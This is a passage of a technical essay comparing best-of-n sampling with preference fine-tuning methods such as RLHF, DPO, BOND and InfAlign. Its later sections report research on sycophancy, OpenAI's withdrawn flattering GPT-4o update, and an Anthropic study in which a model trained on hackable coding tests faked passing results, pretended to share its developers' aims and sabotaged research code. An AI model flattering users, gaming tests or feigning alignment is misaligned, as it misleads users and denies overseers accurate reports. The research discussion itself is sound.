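| Reuse of work between samples | None | Assumption |

With these values, training took about $1.04 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and one pass through either model takes $7.5 \times 10^{12}$. Best-of-64 adds 63 generations and 64 scorings, or 127 passes, for each summary, so its extra operations exceed those of the training run after about 1.1 million summaries.

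That number rises quickly if the developer samples more efficiently. All 64 summaries are of the same post, so each model can process the post once, store the result, and reuse it. This caching cuts the extra work per query from 71,120 tokens to 6,608. The developer can also draw fewer samples or use a smaller preference model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), a study of preference training on the same summarisation task, found that a preference model much smaller than the policy selected among samples almost as well as one of the same size.

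| Method | 6.7-billion scorer | 1.3-billion scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, no caching | 1.1 million | 1.8 million |
| Best-of-16, no caching | 4.5 million | 7.6 million |
| Best-of-64, caching | 12 million | 21 million |
| Best-of-16, caching | 39 million | 80 million |

Training time is already given in GPU-days, so the assumed processor speed affects only the estimated time to answer a query, which is 25 GPU-seconds in the first case. If the processors run at half that speed, each query takes twice as long, and training saves GPU time overall after half as many queries. The figures with caching are probably too high, because a processor that generates one token at a time runs far below its peak speed unless it handles many requests together.

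A developer rarely gets a good policy from a single training run, and ten runs would multiply every figure in the table by ten. But even 80 million queries is only eight each from 10 million users. A research group that needs a few thousand good answers is better off sampling, while a company with a popular assistant has a strong reason to train.

Training can also save money by making a small model good enough to replace a large one. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on a learned preference model, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

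### Waiting, streaming and weights that work alone

Best-of-n also makes users wait. Assistants usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, but best-of-n can't show the first word until every candidate is complete and has a score. At 50 tokens per second, a 300-token answer would take at least six seconds to appear, even with all the candidates running in parallel. Anthropic's crowdworkers experienced this delay in 2022. Token-level guidance can show words as the model generates them, but it requires extra computation for each token.

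A fine-tuned model is also easier to release, because anyone who downloads its weights can run it with ordinary software and get the effects of the preference training. If the developer relied on best-of-n instead, users would also have to run the preference model, and anyone who left it out would get the untuned model's behaviour.

The case for sampling is strongest when preferences change often. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that a developer who fine-tunes must retrain the language model whenever human preferences change, whereas best-of-n needs only a new preference model. Best-of-n also works with a closed model, because someone who rents access can still sample several answers and score them.

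Developers can also adjust the strength of best-of-n for each query by changing $n$. Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n approximates a tilted distribution whose $\beta$ depends on $n$. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, tilting raises their mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$. The best of $n$ samples raises it by $\sigma m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The two gains are equal when $\beta = \sigma/m_n$, which is $0.97\sigma$ for 4 samples, $0.57\sigma$ for 16 and $0.43\sigma$ for 64. Changing $n$ therefore has much the same effect as retraining with a different penalty.

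Companies can offer both fine-tuned models and guided decoding. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat models, which use more compute per query, often rely on techniques related to best-of-n. When customers pay for the extra samples, cost is much less of a reason for a company to avoid them.

### Training on the best samples

A developer can also do the sampling during training, so that users don't have to wait for it later. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a preference model selects the best ones, and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate them. Lambert calls this rejection sampling, though many papers use that name for best-of-n itself. He describes it as one of the most widely used but least documented methods of preference training, and lists Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models, among those trained with it. Successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more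 answers per prompt.

The developer can keep the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, the top five scores overall include two answers to one prompt and none to another. Selecting answers overall is risky with a preference model trained on comparisons, because training with the Bradley-Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt. A prompt may drop out of the training data only because the preference model happens to score all its answers low.

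The name comes from a statistical method that draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and rejects some of the draws. Accepting each answer with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, gives exactly the tilted distribution. In the toy case of the blue sky with $\beta = 1$, this accepts every good answer, 37% of vague ones and 14% of wrong ones. The probabilities among accepted answers are, as before, 0.28 for wrong, 0.38 for vague and 0.34 for good. Getting an accepted answer takes 3.4 draws on average.

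Nobody knows $r_{\max}$ for a real language model, so a developer has to estimate it or use a simpler selection rule. Lambert cites two methods that formalised this kind of training. RAFT applies it to several types of media, and Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO) relates it to other ways of training on preferences.

Repeating the procedure makes it much stronger. Suppose the toy model learns to copy best-of-2 perfectly, so it gives the wrong answer 36% of the time. The best of two samples from this new model is then wrong only 13% of the time, the same as best-of-4 from the original model. In general, $k$ rounds of best-of-$n$ are equivalent to best-of-$n^k$. Three rounds with 16 samples each would match best-of-4,096 while using only 48 samples per training prompt, and the final model would need one sample per query.

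Sampling from a fixed model can't match this advantage of training. But training also compounds errors in the preference model. In the earlier toy case with an overrated nonsense answer, the same three rounds would raise the chance of that answer from 0.1% to 98%. Real training also copies its examples imperfectly.

### Distilling the whole best-of-n distribution

In *BOND* (2024), Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed training a model to match the full best-of-n distribution instead of imitating a set of selected answers. They wanted the quality of best-of-n without having to generate and score n answers for each query.

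The target has a simple form. Let $u(y)$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score below $y$. If no two answers have the same score and each is individually rare, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,u(y)^{n-1}.$$

Since $u^{n-1} = e^{(n-1)\log u}$, this is the tilted distribution for a reward of $\log u$ and a penalty of $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. A developer can therefore train a policy towards best-of-n with ordinary reinforcement learning by replacing each score with the logarithm of its rank. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) likewise puts best-of-n in the same class as the policies that training produces.

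The new reward mostly discourages bad answers. Moving an answer from the 10th percentile to the median raises its reward by 1.6, but moving it from the 90th to the 99th raises it by only 0.10. Like best-of-n, the new reward depends on how answers rank and not on the size of their scores, which limits the damage from one hugely overrated answer.

To measure how far the policy is from its target, Sessa and colleagues use the Jeffreys divergence, which combines the KL divergences in both directions. Suppose the policy in the toy case matches best-of-2 except that it never gives the good answer and splits that answer's probability proportionally between the other two. The divergence from the policy to the target is only 0.21 nats, because it averages over answers that the policy gives. The divergence from the target to the policy is infinite, because best-of-2 sometimes gives an answer that the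 policy never does. The first direction discourages answers that the target rarely gives, while the second discourages the policy from missing any that the target gives.

*BOND* also uses a moving anchor, meaning the model whose samples define the target improves during training. This lets repeated steps compound, as they do when a developer trains on the best samples several times. Sessa and colleagues report that BOND outperformed other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks with Gemma models. *BoNBoN* reports high win rates with little change to other aspects of the answers.

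### InfAlign: training a model for best-of-n

Methods that distil best-of-n assume that the finished model will write one answer per query. If the developer also plans to use best-of-n after training, a different policy may be better.

Suppose we rate each answer by its percentile among the reference model's answers. Policy A always writes an answer at the 70th percentile. Policy B writes one at the 95th percentile half the time and one at the 30th the other half. With one sample each, A beats the reference model 70% of the time and B beats it 62.5% of the time. If every model uses best-of-4, A beats the reference model only 24% of the time and B beats it 76% of the time, because at least one of B's four samples is usually at the 95th percentile.

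Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, prove that a developer can train for such a decoding method by solving the usual KL-penalised problem with a different reward. Finding the exact reward is impractical for a real language model, so they use an approximation in three steps:

1. For each training prompt, sample 100 answers from the reference model. If a new answer beats 83 of them, its calibrated score is $u = 0.83$.
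2. Transform this score to suit the decoding method. For best-of-4, they use $e^{10u}$, which makes a rise from 0.9 to 1 worth 148 times as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.5.
3. Train the policy with PPO on the transformed score.

The same approach can make a model safer. An attacker may ask for something harmful many times and keep the worst answer, so the developer wants a policy whose worst answer is still acceptable. In the example, A's worst of four answers beats the reference model's worst of four 99% of the time, compared with 77% for B's. A transformation such as $-e^{-10u}$ favours policies like A because it penalises the lowest scores most heavily.

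Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2, a Google language model, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and OpenAI's summarisation data. Under best-of-4, its win rates were up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries than those of the best other training method tested. The other methods included *BOND* and *BoNBoN*. Win rates on harmlessness, judged by the worst of several answers, were up to 5% higher. Calibration also helped when the model wrote only one answer, except on summaries, where it roughly matched the other methods.

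These gains are modest, and they were measured with a larger preference model, which agreed with human choices about 77% of the time, rather than by people. Still, they fit Nakano and colleagues' suspicion that PPO added little to best-of-n in WebGPT because it made the answers less varied. *InfAlign* avoids rewarding a policy for being reliable at the expense of its best samples.

### DPO: training on comparisons without a preference model

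All the methods above need a preference model, but DPO, introduced in 2023, does not. It starts from the formula for the tilted distribution and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The term with $Z$ is impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Replacing the optimal policy with the policy in training gives the DPO loss for an answer $y^+$ that someone chose over $y^-$:

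$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

We can check this in the toy case with $\beta = 1$. The tilted distribution multiplies the vague answer's probability by 1.26 and the wrong answer's by 0.46. The logarithms of these factors differ by 1, which is the original gap between the two answers' rewards.

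DPO needs no sampling during training, and developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them, so a run is much simpler than one with PPO. DPO gives the most weight to comparisons that the policy currently gets wrong.

That simplicity has a drawback, because the loss rewards only a wider gap between the two answers. Suppose the toy policy halves the probability of the vague answer, which was the chosen one, from 0.30 to 0.15 and cuts the wrong answer's from 0.60 to 0.15. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41, although the chosen answer has become less likely. The lost probability can only go to the good answer in this example, but in a real model it may go to text that appears in no comparison. Lambert mentions this as a possible reason why methods that sample during training often do better.

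### Why a separate preference model can still help

In theory, a separate preference model shouldn't help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same solution if training is exact and the preference model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. Sampling new answers also adds no information about what people want, because the preference model learned only from the same comparisons that DPO uses.

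In practice, it did help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this with Pythia models, a family of small open language models, trained on OpenAI's summarisation comparisons. It then improved the trained policies with *online DPO*, in which the policy writes 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that a preference model scores highest and lowest become a new training pair. The loss and other settings were the same as in ordinary DPO. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

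| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO with two passes through the data | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO did about six points better even when both methods started from the supervised model and took the same number of training steps. Nearly tripling the number of training prompts barely changed the result, so more prompts didn't seem to be the reason. The advantage also didn't depend on a wide range of training comparisons. When the researchers used only comparisons between the supervised model's own samples, online DPO still improved the DPO model.

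They think the best explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A preference model can learn a fairly simple rule for good summaries from limited data, and training then searches only for policies that do well under that rule. DPO has to learn how to write summaries directly, which may take more data.

If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which are almost as easy to write as to judge. Online DPO improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. They also replaced human preferences with a score for overlap with a particular human-written summary. To judge by that score, a model would have to know the human-written summary, and then it could simply write it. Online DPO gave no improvement in this test.

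Both results fit the prediction, but they don't rule out other explanations. Two-word summaries may leave any method little room for improvement. The experiments also used small models on one main task, and GPT-4o was the judge.

If the explanation is right, it supports having a preference model but not specifically training against one, because best-of-n benefits from the same difference between judging and writing. The study used best-of-n to test its preference models, and found that separate models chose better samples than the scores implied by a DPO policy did. Preference models that add up token probabilities, as GenARM's does, did worse than models that score the whole answer.

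### What developers use now

Developers of leading models still train them on preferences, but many training recipes have replaced the learned preference model or use it in only one stage. The makers of the most complex models don't publish their full methods, so the clearest evidence comes from more open projects. The table follows Lambert's account of these projects.

| Models | Main training after pretraining | Role of a learned preference model |
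|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Supplies the reward |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Imitation, DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks | DPO takes its place |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks, fine-tuning on selected samples, then more reinforcement learning | Helps supply the reward in the last stage |
| Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 (2025) | Include direct training on preference pairs | Direct training takes its place |
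| MiMo-V2-Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 | Separate training of specialist models, then distillation into one | Not specified |

The biggest change is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. It suits mathematics and code, where an automatic check is harder to fool than a preference model. Tülu 3 used it on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek made it the main stage of R1's training and used preference models near the end to improve answers to general requests.

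These automatic checks also give developers a new reason to train. During training, a company can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution. It doesn't know the solution to a new problem from a user, so it can't use the same check to choose among samples at decoding time. But the trained model can still apply what it learned from the problems with known solutions. Code is a partial exception, since a user may supply tests.

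For matching people's taste, DPO is the main alternative to a learned preference model. Lambert says several comparisons have found reinforcement learning slightly better, but he recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on AI-generated preference data because it is simple and works well. He expects reasoning models, which developers train mainly by reinforcement learning, to renew investment in using it for preferences too. He thinks this will eventually make the infrastructure more robust and secure reinforcement learning's lead over DPO.

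Some preference data is now made without comparing answers. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the chosen answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, relying on the larger model usually being better. This worked well enough for both teams to adopt it independently, although it can teach only the differences between those two models.

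In the newest recipes, developers often train separate specialist models, for example in different subjects, and then combine them. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Here, too, developers train the gains from a more expensive process into one model that is cheaper to run.

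### Small adapters instead of full fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model while keeping each original weight matrix $W$ fixed. It learns two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even with very small adapters. Those experiments used automatically checked answers, so they don't show whether LoRA does as well with a learned preference model, whose errors a policy can exploit.

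If adapters do work as well, they weaken one of the main arguments for best-of-n. A developer could keep one base model, store a small adapter for each set of preferences, and switch between them without loading a new model. Each adapter would still need its own training run, in which the policy generates answers for the preference model to score. Adapters therefore save memory and storage, but best-of-n may still take less compute for preferences that only a few users share.

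## 2023 to 2026: What fine-tuning changes besides the preference score

Comparisons of the compute needed for fine-tuning and best-of-n assume that both give equally good answers, and researchers usually measure answer quality with a preference score or a win rate. Two systems with the same score can still differ in how varied their answers are, how they handle unfamiliar requests and how readily they agree with a mistaken user. The models Anthropic fine-tuned in 2022, for instance, gained or lost other abilities depending on their size. To tell whether training causes such a difference, researchers need a control that uses the same preference model to guide decoding.

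### Unfamiliar inputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran this control in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, comparing supervised training, PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model. All three used Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, LLaMA 7B. In the first task, the models learned to summarise Reddit posts and then had to summarise news articles. The preference model was trained on about 64,000 of OpenAI's summary comparisons, and GPT-4 judged each summary against a human-written one.

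Best-of-16 did better than PPO, and PPO did better than supervised training, on both Reddit posts and news articles. All three did worse on the news articles, by similar amounts. The preference model remained accurate on news, picking the summary that people preferred in 71.6% of pairs, compared with 75.8% on Reddit. People also agreed with one another less often about news summaries, so the preference model may not have become less reliable. Kirk and colleagues concluded that best-of-16 did worse on news because the supervised model wrote worse candidates.

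The ranking changed when the task was to follow instructions, with PPO beating best-of-16 on every test set. For this task, Kirk and colleagues used models released by AlpacaFarm, an open research project. On a varied set of user requests, all three methods did worse than on familiar instructions, by about the same amount. The hardest set asked for several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. PPO's performance dropped much less on this set than the supervised model's. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the ranking changed, but noted that the tasks and training procedures differed.

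This study is often cited for the claim that RLHF generalises better than supervised training. Its best-of-16 results show that, for summaries, a developer can get at least as much benefit from the preference model without PPO. The instruction-following results are better evidence that the training itself helps.

GPT-4 may also have exaggerated PPO's advantage on the news articles. In a small check with 25 articles, it preferred PPO's summaries to the human-written ones 24% of the time and the supervised model's 8% of the time. Human judges preferred each model's summaries 30% of the time. The researchers froze 80% of the layers when training the summarisation models, so the results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

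The researchers repeated the summarisation test with OPT, another family of open models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained on one kind of Reddit post, such as short ones, and tested on the rest. A separate preference model scored the summaries. PPO scored higher than best-of-n at the middle sizes but lower at the largest. To save compute, the researchers had tried only one PPO learning rate in several runs at the two largest sizes. Unequal tuning may therefore explain part of this reversal, although the learning rate made little difference where they did vary it.

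Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on the generalisation error of trained policies. The bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features. The data may well not cover the features of an unfamiliar request, and the bound doesn't show whether PPO should generalise better than best-of-n.

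### Variety of answers

Kirk and colleagues also measured how much the summaries varied. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and compared them by counting distinct words and short phrases, by using a language model to compare their meanings, and by checking how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied each other. PPO's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the supervised model's on the first two measures, but the third showed no meaningful difference.

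They then took one summary of each post and measured variety across the whole set. PPO's summaries were again less varied on some measures, though the gap was much smaller. Best-of-16's summaries were at least about as varied as the supervised model's on the first two measures, so the preference model alone can't explain why PPO's summaries of different posts resembled one another. Researchers call this narrowing towards one style *mode collapse*.

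They did not measure best-of-16 on repeated summaries of the same post, where PPO lost the most variety. Best-of-16 would certainly lose some variety there too, because it favours the answers that score highest. In the toy case of the blue sky, two answers match 46% of the time when they come from the reference model and 70% of the time when they come from best-of-16. If a model is equally likely to write any of 1,000 answers, best-of-16 reduces the entropy, a measure of variety, by about 1.84 nats, leaving as much variety as about 160 equally likely answers. Without that measurement, we don't know how much of PPO's loss of variety came from training and how much from favouring high scores.

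PPO itself probably caused some of the loss of variety. A stronger KL penalty should eventually restore variety, because the tilted distribution approaches the reference model as $\beta$ grows. But when Kirk and colleagues tried $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, higher penalties gave less varied and generally worse summaries, so PPO must have ended up some distance from the exact optimum.

Later work suggests that a single measure of variety can mislead. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished text, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

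Fine-tuning can also make a model's probabilities less informative. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, but *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, warns that they may lose this calibration after RLHF, which shifts probability towards the more likely answers. Best-of-n also changes how often each answer appears, but a developer can still read the original probabilities from the unchanged model.

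Variety matters most for tasks such as writing stories or searching for inputs that make another model misbehave. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised models may be better for these tasks and for generating best-of-n samples.

### Sycophancy that starts in the preference data

A language model is sycophantic if it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with their mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 by up to 27%.

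The researchers first looked for a cause in the comparisons. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also favored truthful responses. A single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points.

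They then tested the effect of optimising against Claude 2's preference model, which was trained partly on such data. For best-of-n, they sampled up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. For reinforcement learning, they tracked Claude 2 during its training. They measured three kinds of sycophancy.

| Kind of sycophancy | Best-of-n, as n grew | Reinforcement learning, as training went on |
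|---|---|---|
| Praising a text more when the user likes it | No clear change reported | Rose |
| Changing an answer to fit the user's guess | Fell | No clear rise reported |
| Repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet | Fell | Rose |

The two methods in the last row started from different models, and Claude 2's training used its own mix of prompts, so the row doesn't establish that training adds sycophancy and sampling removes it. Sharma and colleagues left the interaction between the preference model and the optimisation method to future work. They also note that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised training probably contributed.

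Best-of-n revealed a fault in the preference model. The researchers made a less sycophantic version by adding a short dialogue to the start of each conversation it scored. In this dialogue, the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-n consistently gave less sycophantic responses with this version than with the original.

In another test, the preference model compared persuasive responses that agreed with 266 popular misconceptions against truthful ones. It preferred the sycophantic response 95% of the time over a truthful response that only corrected the user. When the truthful response also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it, but still chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so more labels of the same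 kind might not fix the problem.

### When the same fault has different effects

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a biased preference model makes sycophancy worse under each method. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its other answers. Under the tilted distribution, the probability of agreement changes by

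$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief, or almost always does, then $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and moderate optimisation changes little. For best-of-n with no tied scores, the change is

$$n\,p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[u^{n-1} \mid \text{agrees}] - \mathbb{E}[u^{n-1} \mid \text{does not agree}]\big),$$

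where $u$ is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Both methods amplify agreement when it is overrepresented among high-scoring answers, but they weight those answers differently.

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue and adds, "I think it reflects the sea." The preference model now scores the wrong answer 1.5 instead of 0, while the vague and good answers still score 1 and 2.

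| Method | Chance of agreeing with the user |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 63% |
| Best-of-2 | 72% |
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.25 | 43% |
| Best-of-16 | 19% |

Both methods increase agreement when applied weakly and reduce it when applied strongly, because the truthful answer still has the highest score. If the preference model had scored the wrong answer above 2, stronger optimisation would have made agreement nearly certain. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement rose under one method and fell under the other. These opposite results could therefore come from different amounts of optimisation against the same preference model.

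Shapira and colleagues tested the theory with three open preference models. For each question containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30 to 40% of questions. Best-of-n increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as predicted. Some of the difference in scores may reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions for the two sets.

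They also found that a PPO model was more sycophantic than the supervised model it was trained from. This is a weaker test because they do not state that PPO used the same preference model as their best-of-n experiment. They also measured sycophancy on all the questions together, so the result doesn't show whether PPO had opposite effects on the two groups.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative. In the example with $\beta = 1$, this is 0.14 points, which returns the tilted distribution to 60% agreement. The same penalty would leave best-of-2 at 72%, because the wrong answer's new score of 1.36 still ranks between the other two. Lowering that rate would take a penalty of more than 0.5, enough to rank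 the wrong answer last.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several changes that had each looked useful on its own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

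OpenAI's routine tests missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

In this account, the main fault was the combined reward, so best-of-n with the same reward could also have favoured flattering answers. OpenAI does not describe testing this. To correct the behaviour, it first changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and then spent about a day restoring the previous version. In an earlier post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to change both its training and its system prompts.

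### When a model learns to cheat

Unlike best-of-n, fine-tuning can change how a language model behaves when its responses aren't being scored. Best-of-n can still select flattering responses if the preference model favors them. Anthropic researchers studied a serious case of the changes fine-tuning can cause in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of the company's real coding environments, where those tricks worked. One trick was to end a program early so that the tests appeared to pass.

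The model learned to cheat on tests, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage research code. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like evaluations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks as an agent.

Preventing the cheating helped, as did using more varied prompts in the later safety training and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. With the last measure, called *inoculation prompting*, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. This suggests that the harm depended on what the model had learned to associate with cheating.

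Best-of-n with the same faulty tests would also have selected programs that cheated, but it could not have made the model more deceptive in an unrelated conversation, because it does not change the model's weights. No experiment is needed to establish this difference, which holds unless the developer later trains on the selected programs.

It is less clear how far the result applies to learned preference models. Ending a program early to fake a passing test is plainly cheating, and language models are trained on plenty of text that links cheating with other misconduct. Writing a longer or more flattering answer because it scores well is much more ambiguous. A policy that exploits a preference model may therefore learn to write such answers without becoming deceptive in general. But flattery can involve false statements, so training that rewards it might have wider effects. An experiment to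 test this would have to train one policy against a preference model with a known flaw, use the same preference model for best-of-n, and test both systems on unrelated tasks with the preference model switched off.

### What guidance leaves in place

An unchanged model also remains prone to the same errors. Best-of-n can make any given answer at most $n$ times as likely as before, since the answer has to appear among the $n$ samples. If a model truthfully answers a question about some misconception only once in 10,000 samples, best-of-16 will return a truthful answer at most 0.16% of the time, even with a perfect scorer.

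Sharma and colleagues came close to testing this limit. They instructed the helpful-only Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses to each misconception, and selected one with a hypothetical scorer that always preferred truthful responses. For about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was still sycophantic because none of the 4,096 was truthful. With Claude 2's preference model, the figure was about three quarters, so in roughly half of the hardest cases the model scored a sycophantic response above a truthful one. They did not train the sycophantic model against either scorer, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could do better.

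Any improvement from guidance also disappears when the scorer is removed. The effects of fine-tuning last longer, but it doesn't necessarily remove a model's older tendencies. *RLHF Deciphered* cites an analysis in which models trained with RLHF expressed more positive sentiment towards every group of people, yet their biases between groups were similar to those of the original models.
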